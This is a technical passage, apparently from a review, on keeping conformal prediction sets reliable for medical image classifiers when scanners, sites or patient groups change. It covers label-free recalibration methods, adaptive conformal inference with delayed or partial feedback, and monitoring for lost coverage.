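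The researchers compared the method with weighted calibration on another collection. Weighting did better when the labelled source images included the target's style, and slightly worse when the source images were all photographs and the target was infographics. The classifier there was very confident on nearly every image, and the second estimate of β alone didn't improve coverage.

### Scaling by entropy

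Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, use entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability:

h = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

It is 0 when one label has all the probability and largest when every label has the same. For a 90% target:

1. Compute the entropy for each unlabelled target image.
2. Find the 90th percentile of these values, u.
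3. Multiply every probability by u, or by u² for a stronger correction, and compare the result with the old LAC cut-off. If u is below 1, leave the probabilities alone.

In the earlier example of a second hospital, the prediction set missed a severe case because grade 3 had a probability of 0.12 and the cut-off was 0.20. If u is 1.3, multiplying the probability by u gives 0.156, which is still below the cut-off. Multiplying by u² gives 0.203, so grade 3 enters the set.

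The method assumes that entropy rises with the difficulty of the target images, and it has no proved bound on coverage. Before scaling, an extended version also updates the network on the target images to lower the entropy of its predictions. The table shows results at a 90% coverage target, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. RxRx1 is the collection of cell images on which Joshi and colleagues tested their method. The satellite images come from later years than the calibration images.

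| Images | Old threshold | Scaled by u² | Scaled by u², network updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 (cells) | 84% (81.8) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R (art and drawings) | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| Satellite images | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

Scaling restored coverage under the milder shifts but not on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a similar network had misclassified, scaling raised coverage only from 3% to 27%. Kasa and colleagues find that harder shifts need a higher power of u, but a hospital can't identify the right power without labels.

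Some of the gain on ImageNet-R may come from larger sets. Adding labels until their raw probabilities summed to 90%, without calibration, gave 69% coverage with 20.9 labels, almost the same as scaling. On ImageNet-V2, scaling was clearly better than this rule, which needed 11.7 labels for 88% coverage. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, found that coverage fell below target on ImageNet-V2 for every model they tested, even though the dataset's creators had tried to match the original photographs.

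Medical tasks have few classes, which severely limits the method. With two classes, such as tumour and no tumour, entropy in natural logarithms is at most 0.69, so the factor u never exceeds 1 and the method never changes a prediction set. With five retinopathy grades, u can't exceed 1.61, compared with 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand classes.

### Calibrating on guessed labels

Another approach, pseudo-calibration, treats the classifier's top prediction for each target image as the true label and then calibrates as usual. It needs no source images, so it suits a hospital that receives a model without its labelled data for privacy reasons. This situation motivates *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025). *Calibrating Without Labels* (Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger, 2025) proposes a version of pseudo-calibration for the same situation and reports that density-ratio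 weighting performs poorly in practice even with source labels.

Using the classifier's top answers as guessed labels tends to make the threshold too strict. The classifier gives its top answer at least as high a probability as the true label, so wrong guesses get scores that are too low. In a two-class task, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so the LAC probability cut-off is also at least 0.5. Except in ties, no prediction set can then contain both labels, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

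Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a lower bound for a score based on the label's lead over its closest rival:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − γρ

Here L is the classifier's average loss at the source, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer with a narrow lead counts as something between 0 and 1. ρ is the average distance that images of each class move between source and target, and γ is the most that the lead can change per unit of distance. The bound assumes that class frequencies stay the same and that images of each class move only a limited distance. With a 90% target, a loss of 0.15 and a shift term of 0.10, it guarantees 65% coverage. A hospital can estimate L from the old labelled images, but it has to assume a value for ρ because it doesn't know the class of each new image.

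Siahkali and colleagues' improved method, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, keeps the model's guess as the label when entropy is low and substitutes a random label when it is high. Random labels usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold. The method sets the entropy cutoff on labelled source images, using the fewest random labels that give nominal coverage on those images. They prove that coverage is at least as high as when using the guesses alone, but not that it reaches the target.

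They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR photographs in 10 or 100 classes, after changing the images' appearance and adding noise. The table gives some of their results at an 80% target, again with labels per set in brackets. The last column shows the results if true target labels had been available.

| Images | Old threshold | Guessed labels | Source-tuned | Entropy scaling | True labels |
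|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong noise | 24% (0.41) | 33% (0.80) | 53% (2.27) | 62% (3.11) | 80% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, mild noise | 76% (0.91) | 70% (0.79) | 90% (1.46) | 77% (0.95) | 80% (1.02) |
| CIFAR-10, medium noise | 52% (0.86) | 49% (0.80) | 91% (3.84) | 61% (1.18) | 80% (2.34) |
| CIFAR-100, mild noise | 75% (4.52) | 42% (0.80) | 93% (15.23) | 95% (17.30) | 80% (5.76) |

Setting the threshold with plain guessed labels can make coverage much worse. On CIFAR-100, coverage with the old threshold was only five points below target, but guessed labels reduced it to 42%. Source tuning overshot the target on the same images, producing prediction sets with almost three times as many labels as necessary, but fell far short on the noisy digits. A hospital without labels couldn't tell which of these errors had occurred.

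### Converting labelled images to the new scanner's appearance

Doula's method, conformal calibration transfer, carries real labels over from the source. It needs pairs of unlabelled images that show the same case on both scanners:

1. Train a network on the pairs to convert an image from the old scanner into one that looks as if it came from the new scanner.
2. Convert the labelled calibration images and keep their labels.
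3. Compare the classifier's confidence on converted images and on real ones from the new scanner. At each confidence level, subtract the share of converted images below it from the share of real images below it. Take the largest difference, add a margin for sampling error, and call the result δ.
4. Calibrate on the converted images with α − δ in place of α, or with 0 if δ is larger than α.

The method assumes that both images in a pair have the same label, and that the remaining mismatch in the true labels' scores exceeds the mismatch in confidence by at most ε. If δ is no larger than α, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, with high probability over the unlabelled images. Measuring ε requires target labels. Doula used the test labels to estimate it on corrupted photographs and found a typical value below one percentage point and a worst case of 4.4 points.

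With 1,000 real and 1,000 converted images and 95% confidence, Doula's formula gives a sampling margin of 9.4 percentage points, which uses up nearly all of a 10% error allowance. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 22,000 images of each kind.

On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs with a 90% target, conversion alone gave 89% coverage with 37.2 labels per set, much the same as calibration with true target labels. Adding the confidence correction raised coverage to 92% and set size to 44.4 labels. When the images changed from radar to colour satellite images, conversion alone gave 90% coverage with 1.04 labels per set, and adding the correction gave 99% with 2.51. The main comparison omits the old, unadjusted threshold, so the size of the improvement over it is unclear.

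Pathology already has suitable pairs, such as the 449 prostate slides that Olsson and colleagues had on two scanners, but those slides also had diagnoses. A laboratory that can rescan its labelled slides can use the new images for ordinary recalibration and doesn't need a conversion network. Conversion makes more sense for retinal photographs, because a clinic can't retake last year's photographs but can photograph some new patients with both cameras. It is less suited to a new hospital, where the patients and grading may differ as well as the camera.

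### An unknown mixture of known groups

Sometimes the new patients come from the same groups as the old ones but in unknown proportions. If each image's group is on record, separate thresholds for the groups are enough. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, deal with the case where it isn't. They train a domain classifier on the old data to estimate the probability λₖ that an image belongs to group k. The threshold is the smallest q for which

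Σ λₖ · mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where nₖ is the number of calibration images in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score q or less. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 covers 95% of group A and 75% of group B. If the new image is equally likely to come from either, the weighted coverage is 85%, so a 90% target needs a higher threshold.

One version sets a threshold for each image from that image's probabilities. Another averages the probabilities over all the target images to set a single threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that the averaged version has at least nominal coverage if the domain classifier correctly estimates the average share of each group in every possible mixture.

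They claim the same for the per-image version with a perfect domain classifier, but the proof has a gap. It treats the new image's score as a random draw from its likely groups, although images that look like it may be unusually hard for their group. Suppose 70% of patients belong to group A, where the true label always has a low score. In group B the score is high for half the patients, and those patients' images look just like group A's. For all images that look this way, the domain classifier correctly gives group A a probability of 82%. A low threshold then seems to cover 0.82 × 100% + 0.18 × 50% = 91%, which meets the 90% target, so the method uses it. But it misses all the hard cases in group B, which are 15% of patients, so actual coverage is 85%. The averaged version would correctly estimate the low threshold's coverage at 85% and use a higher one.

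Wang and colleagues divided ImageNet classes into 26 groups and tested 100 mixtures at a 90% coverage target. With LAC and a vision transformer, the standard deviation of coverage across mixtures fell from 2.6 percentage points with the old threshold to 0.9 with per-image thresholds and 0.6 with the averaged version. Average coverage was between 90% and 92% in all three cases. They don't report set sizes for this comparison.

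A third version uses no group labels and gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new image. It also reduced the variation, but by less, and it has no proof.

None of this applies to a new scanner, because the domain classifier's probabilities over the old groups always add up to 1. The classifier therefore assigns the new scanner's images to those groups even when they belong to none of them.

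### When the classifier is confidently wrong

Suppose a new retinal camera blurs away the lesions of 20% of patients, all of whom have retinopathy. The classifier gives each of them a 0.99 probability of "no retinopathy". At the old hospital, only 10% of images received such a confident prediction. The other 80% of images look the same as before. With the old 90% threshold, the prediction sets contain the correct label for 90% of the unchanged images and none of the blurred ones, so overall coverage is 72%.

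Test-time recalibration makes this slightly worse. The blurred images add to the confident ones, so 12.5% of old images fell below the level that 10% of new images fall below. The second estimate of β is 28%, so the method uses the smaller estimate, 12.5%, and recalibrates for 87.5% coverage. Actual coverage drops to 70%. The method has no safeguard against lowering the threshold.

Entropy scaling can't help either, because the blurred images have an entropy of about 0.07, which lowers the 90th percentile of entropy. Pseudo-calibration treats the model's wrong predictions as true labels and gives them almost perfect scores. Source tuning keeps these predictions because their entropy is low.

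Calibration transfer could succeed here. A good conversion network would learn from the pairs to blur the lesions, so a labelled severe image would lose its lesions but keep its label. Its score would rise to nearly 1, and so would the threshold. The prediction sets would then be very large, which is appropriate when the camera hides the disease. But if the network failed to learn the blur, the confidence check might not reveal the failure. Doula acknowledges that shifts that don't affect such signals are hard to detect without target labels.

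### Do these methods help on average?

These methods may still be worth using, because a hospital without labels has to choose some threshold, and an adjusted one should lose less coverage on average than the old one. The evidence from everyday images mostly supports this. Across the six datasets that Kasa and colleagues tested, the average shortfall from the 90% target was 25 points with the old threshold and 14 with scaling by u². Across the nine combinations of dataset and noise level that Siahkali and colleagues report, the average shortfall from the 80% target was 26 points with the old threshold, 9 with entropy scaling and 4 with source tuning. Plain guessed labels increased the shortfall to 34 points.

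These averages probably overstate the benefit for hospitals. Noise usually makes a classifier less confident, which is the signal the methods need. That signal was much weaker in the retinal tests described earlier. When classifiers moved from APTOS to IDRiD (with EfficientNet-B0 and LAC) and from UCSD to Noor Eye Hospital, coverage was far below its target, yet the sets averaged fewer than one and a half labels. With three labels at Noor, even the largest possible entropy would lower a probability cut-off of 0.20 only to 0.17.

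Scaling every probability by the same factor, or moving one shared threshold, also gives the same prediction sets as choosing a different coverage target at the old hospital. A hospital could do that without any new method, so the method should be judged on how well it chooses the size of the adjustment. Across the nine combinations, coverage with source tuning missed its target by an average of 11 points, sometimes above and sometimes below. Calibrating on 50 randomly chosen target labels would typically miss an 80% coverage target by about 4 points.

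Reliable coverage of every class requires more labels. Han and colleagues give a procedure that meets the coverage target in all classes at once, with a chosen level of confidence. For five grades, 90% target coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 51 labelled images of each grade for every threshold to be finite. If 5% of patients have severe retinopathy, finding 51 severe cases means grading about 1,000 photographs.

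## Updating the threshold as cases arrive, and detecting lost coverage

A threshold set using local labels stays correct only until the hospital's cameras, patients or graders change again. If a specialist reads every image anyway, the hospital soon learns whether each prediction set contained the right diagnosis and can keep adjusting the threshold. A hospital with few labels needs another way to detect that coverage has dropped.

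### Adjusting after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard method for this, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level α_t that changes from case to case. For case t, the hospital uses the threshold that calibration gives for a coverage of 1 − α_t. When the true diagnosis arrives, it updates the level:

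α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the diagnosis and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady when one set in ten misses.

The level can drift outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every label, and above 1 it is empty.

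### The long-run guarantee

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses)

and rearranging this gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT)

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, because the level can't go far outside its range. Once it is below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. A single miss lowers it by less than γ, so it never falls below −γ. By the same reasoning it never rises above 1 + γ. The gap between the miss rate and α is therefore at most

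(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT)

This holds for any sequence of patients and any kind of shift. With α_1 = 0.10, it takes 9,100 labelled cases to come within one percentage point of the target at γ = 0.01, and 1,900 at γ = 0.05.

Those figures allow for both overcoverage and undercoverage, and the worst case is overcoverage. The same equation limits undercoverage much more tightly. The number of misses can exceed the permitted tenth of cases by at most (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is 11 at γ = 0.01 and 3 at γ = 0.05. Coverage is therefore at least 89% after 1,100 labelled cases with the smaller step and after 300 with the larger one.

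The guarantee does not ensure that the sets are useful. For example, giving nine patients every label and the tenth none achieves exactly 90% coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) warns that ACI may reach its target by reacting to past mistakes without ever learning the right level. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that the guarantee also does not apply to any single case.

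Misses can also cluster. Starting from a level of 0.10 with γ = 0.01, ACI can miss up to 12 cases in a row before it includes every label, or up to 34 if a run of easy cases has raised the level to 0.30.

The proof also assumes that a set with every label always contains the correct one, which is false when patients have diseases that aren't on the classifier's list. If more than 10% of patients have such diseases, the level keeps falling and every patient eventually gets every label, but coverage is still below the target.

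### Choosing the step size

The retinal results described earlier give a rough idea of how quickly ACI could respond. With ResNet-50 and APS, the thresholds from APTOS covered 81.4% of IDRiD at a 90% target and 90.7% at a 95% target. To restore 90% coverage, the working level would have to fall from 0.10 to about 0.054. If every diagnosis arrived immediately, average coverage would come within one point of the target after about 115 patients at γ = 0.01, or 22 at γ = 0.05. (This assumes that coverage changes evenly between the two targets.)

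The larger step makes the threshold less stable. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.10 to −0.035, and at least the next seven patients get every label. Even when nothing is shifting, the level keeps moving around its target. If a working level of α_t produces a miss rate of α_t, its standard deviation is about

√(γα(1 − α)/2)

or 2.1 percentage points at γ = 0.01 and 4.7 at γ = 0.05. Recalibrating on 2/γ labels would give about the same variation, so the smaller step is about as precise as 200 labels and the larger one as 40.

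Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their tests. They also derived a bound on the typical coverage error that is smallest when γ = √(2d), where d is the average change in the ideal level from one case to the next. If the ideal level moves by an average of 0.0001 per case, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.014. However, a hospital doesn't know d, and the bound assumes that the environment varies in a statistically stable way. Permanently replacing a scanner violates that assumption.

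Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI) on stock volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. Coverage over recent cases stayed near the 90% target with ACI, but strayed from it for long periods with a fixed level. The choice of score also mattered, as coverage under ACI swung much more widely when they stopped dividing the stock errors by the predicted volatility.

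Later versions try to choose the step automatically. The 2022 follow-up runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently worked best. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shrinks the step over time, which gives a steadier threshold. In its experiments, a fixed step kept average coverage over recent cases closer to the target, but coverage at any given moment varied far more. A hospital that plots its recent coverage under ACI could therefore see a flat line while the threshold swings widely. However, shrinking steps make the method slow to react to a scanner that arrives years later. Under that paper's schedule, the step at the ten-thousandth case is about a sixteenth of its size at the hundredth.

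In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) revise the old scores as well as the level. Their method updates the prediction model with each new case, then uses the updated model to recompute the errors on all recent cases. Their intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of other online methods. The method depends on a shortcut that exists only for certain regression models. It also doesn't help a hospital with a fixed classifier, because new cases don't change the scores of old images.

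### When diagnoses arrive late

ACI assumes that each diagnosis arrives before the next patient. A biopsy result can take a week, and the classifier may process hundreds of images in that time.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version of ACI in which each outcome arrives a fixed number of cases late. With a delay of five cases, the outcome of case 1 sets the level for case 6, whose outcome sets the level for case 11, and so on. The stream therefore splits into five separate ACI sequences, and the bound on the long-run error becomes five times as large. With a delay of 50 cases and γ = 0.01, the error rate could take 455,000 cases to come within one percentage point of its target.

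A single shared level has a much better guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates one level whenever an outcome arrives, so a delay only lets the level overshoot further. Applying its argument to the same 50-case delay gives about 9,500 cases, hardly more than without a delay.

Overshooting can still be a practical problem because many predictions go out before a correction takes effect, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a month and receives all their diagnoses at the end of the month, and a new camera has reduced coverage to 75%. With γ = 0.01, the first month's 25 misses and 75 hits lower the level from 0.10 to −0.05. Every prediction set in the second month then contains every label, and those 100 hits raise the level to 0.05. The paper's experiments instead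 average the errors in each batch and update the level once. Here that would lower the level only from 0.10 to 0.0985, so a clinic that averages needs a much larger γ.

How much a delay matters also depends on how long the change lasts. A new camera stays in use for years, so a week's delay leaves the threshold poorly set for only about a week. If a smudged lens is clean again after three days, the same delay means that the correction arrives too late and enlarges the prediction sets for normal images. El Halabi and Brandt examined the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations, this ratio explained performance well when successive errors were correlated, but less well when the data switched between distinct regimes.

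### When only some patients get a diagnosis

In screening, often only referred patients get a definitive diagnosis. Suppose a programme refers everyone whose prediction set includes severe retinopathy. If a set wrongly leaves it out, nobody examines the patient or records the miss. Because the recorded cases are then mostly hits, ACI would raise its miscoverage level and shrink the sets. At γ = 0.01, 100 hits in a row would raise the level from 0.10 to 0.20.

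Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a related problem in which the true label is revealed only if it is in the prediction set. In their example, someone searching for a document can identify the right one only if it is among the results. They prove that the average extra loss from not knowing the best threshold in advance shrinks towards zero, provided all cases come from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that condition. Screening is harder than either setting because a person who can't find the document knows that the search failed, whereas a patient whom nobody examines could be healthy or have a disease that was missed.

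The simplest remedy is to examine a random sample of all patients, whatever their prediction sets contain. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) uses random expert review this way to label cell types. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) requests labels for only a small share of cases, and was tested on corrupted everyday photographs. Following patients until their results arrive also takes staff time. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes choosing which cases to follow, and for how long, part of the method.

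### Rare diseases

A rare disease has little influence on the shared level. ACI corrects only overall coverage, so it does not correct poor coverage of severe retinopathy when good coverage of the other grades offsets it.

A hospital can instead keep a separate level for each diagnosis and update only the one that matches the patient's true diagnosis. The limit on excess misses then applies to each disease. Among the first 100 severe cases, the sets would miss at most 21 at γ = 0.01 and 13 at γ = 0.05. If 5% of patients are severe cases, however, finding 100 of them means diagnosing about 2,000 patients. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* also updates each class separately. In its pancreas data, the endocrine cell class took visibly longer to settle when the steps were large.

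### No tests on clinical image streams

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of ACI on a stream of clinical images. In the nearest experiment, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* processed 4,900 chest radiographs from the public PneumoniaMNIST collection in batches of 10 and revealed the labels after each batch. But it retrained the classifier each time instead of adjusting the miscoverage level, and it shuffled the images, so there was no shift to correct. The closest evidence about a severe shift is still the COVID-19 business data described earlier, where ACI restored coverage but made the sets much less informative.

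A hospital could run a proper test on its own archive by replaying the images from a period in which it replaced a scanner and releasing each diagnosis to the algorithm on the date the result came back. The test should report set sizes and coverage for each disease, month by month.

### Detecting a change with 10 to 49 biopsies

Olsson and colleagues, whose prostate system lost its calibration on a new scanner, also measured how quickly a hospital could notice such a failure. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each sample at or below every possible value and takes the largest difference. They drew random samples of increasing size from the outside slides to find how many biopsies the test needed to detect a difference at the 5% significance level. It needed 49 for the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska, where the laboratory also differed, and 12 for Stavanger,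 where the grading differed too.

The changes could be detected with so few slides only because they were large. With several hundred calibration slides, a sample of 49 gives a significant result only if the largest difference is at least about 20 percentage points, and a sample of 10 requires about 43 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take between 200 and 300 slides.

The test probably compared how well the true diagnoses fitted the predictions, so it would have needed the diagnoses as well as the images. Only 20% of the slides in the scanner experiment were benign, compared with 56% of the main calibration set. If the test had compared only the predicted probabilities of cancer, it should have found a difference even with the original scanner, but it didn't.

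A significant result doesn't show what the new coverage is, which diagnoses have lost coverage, or why. It can also mean that the new slides are easier. The samples were also drawn at random from hundreds of slides. At a real hospital, the first ten biopsies could come from two men, since the study had six or seven biopsies per man. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system prospectively.

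### Estimating accuracy without labels

Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, use prediction sets to estimate a classifier's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled images. They use a threshold from the source data to build a LAC set for each image, average the probabilities of the labels in each set, and then average the results over all images. A set with "moderate" at 0.50 and "severe" at 0.25 contributes 0.375, while a set with a single label at 0.95 contributes 0.95, so larger sets lower the estimate.

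The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of network. Lu and colleagues tried two versions, and the table gives the better result in each case. "Rescaled" means they first corrected the classifier's overall confidence with temperature scaling, which adjusts all its outputs by one constant.

| Task and shift | True accuracy, source to target | Error | Error, rescaled | Best other method, rescaled |
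|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, another atlas | 37% to 51% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Breast density, scanner 1 to 2 | 70% to 58% | 21.4 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Breast density, scanner 1 to 3 | 70% to 68% | 17.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Breast density, scanner 1 to 4 | 70% to 51% | 24.4 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Breast density, outside institution | 67% to 52% | 21.1 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Lymph-node tumours, another hospital | 99% to 85% | 8.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

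In all four breast density tests, assuming that accuracy hadn't changed would have given a smaller error than the estimate without rescaling. Rescaling helped considerably, but it requires raw outputs that most commercial products probably don't provide. A hospital also can't tell in advance which version will do better, and on the skin images, rescaling changed which version was better.

These are estimates of accuracy, not coverage, which also depends on how large the sets are.

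### Monitoring by betting

A hospital that ran a 5% significance test on a new sample every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed. Conformal martingales avoid this by accumulating evidence in a way that allows a check after every case. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe them as a betting game:

1. For each new case, compute a p-value, the share of all the scores so far that are at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
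2. Start with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each case, bet on a low p-value, on a high one, or not at all. A bet on a low value multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, and a bet on a high value multiplies it by 0.5 + p.
3. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen limit c.

Without a shift, each multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. A limit of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%.

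Suppose a new scanner makes the true labels fit worse, so that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Betting steadily on low values then increases the stake by about 19% per case, and a stake that starts at 1 reaches 100 after about 27 cases.

WATCH runs two of these games. One uses the scores of the true labels, so it needs diagnoses, and the other uses only the inputs. When the inputs change, WATCH reweights the old scores with estimated density ratios and raises the main alarm only if the reweighted scores still don't fit the new data. A harmless change, such as more young patients whom the model handles well, should then cause no alarm. If the main alarm goes off while the inputs look unchanged, the relationship between images and labels has probably changed, for example because of new grading rules.

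On corrupted CIFAR photographs, slight brightening triggered the ordinary martingale but not WATCH, while severe brightening triggered both. On three tabular datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the miss rate directly. Prinster and colleagues leave the use of WATCH in healthcare to future work.

Ordinary martingales detect a change more slowly after a long period without one. They also add each new score to the comparison pool, so images from a new scanner soon look normal. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, instead compare new scores with a fixed reference set and reserve part of the stake for changes that come late. On ImageNet-C and simulated data, their monitor reacted two to five times faster than earlier ones when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000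 cases.

The monitor needs no labels, because it can track a quantity such as the entropy of the classifier's predictions. However, it has to allow for sampling error in the reference set. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, the simplest allowance is 4.3 percentage points, so the monitor can't reliably detect a smaller change in the average p-value.

### Is coverage actually lower?

An alarm from unlabelled images shows that the images or the classifier's outputs have changed, not that coverage has dropped. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, two standard shift detectors flagged every task, including those where coverage held up. Coverage can also drop without an alarm, because new grading rules can reduce it without changing any image. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) favours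 other hypothesis tests over conformal martingales, citing labelling costs, guarantees and ease of auditing. But any test that uses only unlabelled images would still miss a drop caused by new grading rules alone.

Such an alarm is best used to decide when to collect labels. If a hospital diagnoses 50 randomly chosen patients and the sets have their intended 90% coverage, the chance of 10 or more misses is only 2.5%. That chance rises to 84% if coverage has fallen to 75%, but only to 21% if coverage has fallen to 85%, so the hospital would probably overlook the smaller loss. A sample of 50 is also far too small to check the coverage of a rare grade such as severe retinopathy.
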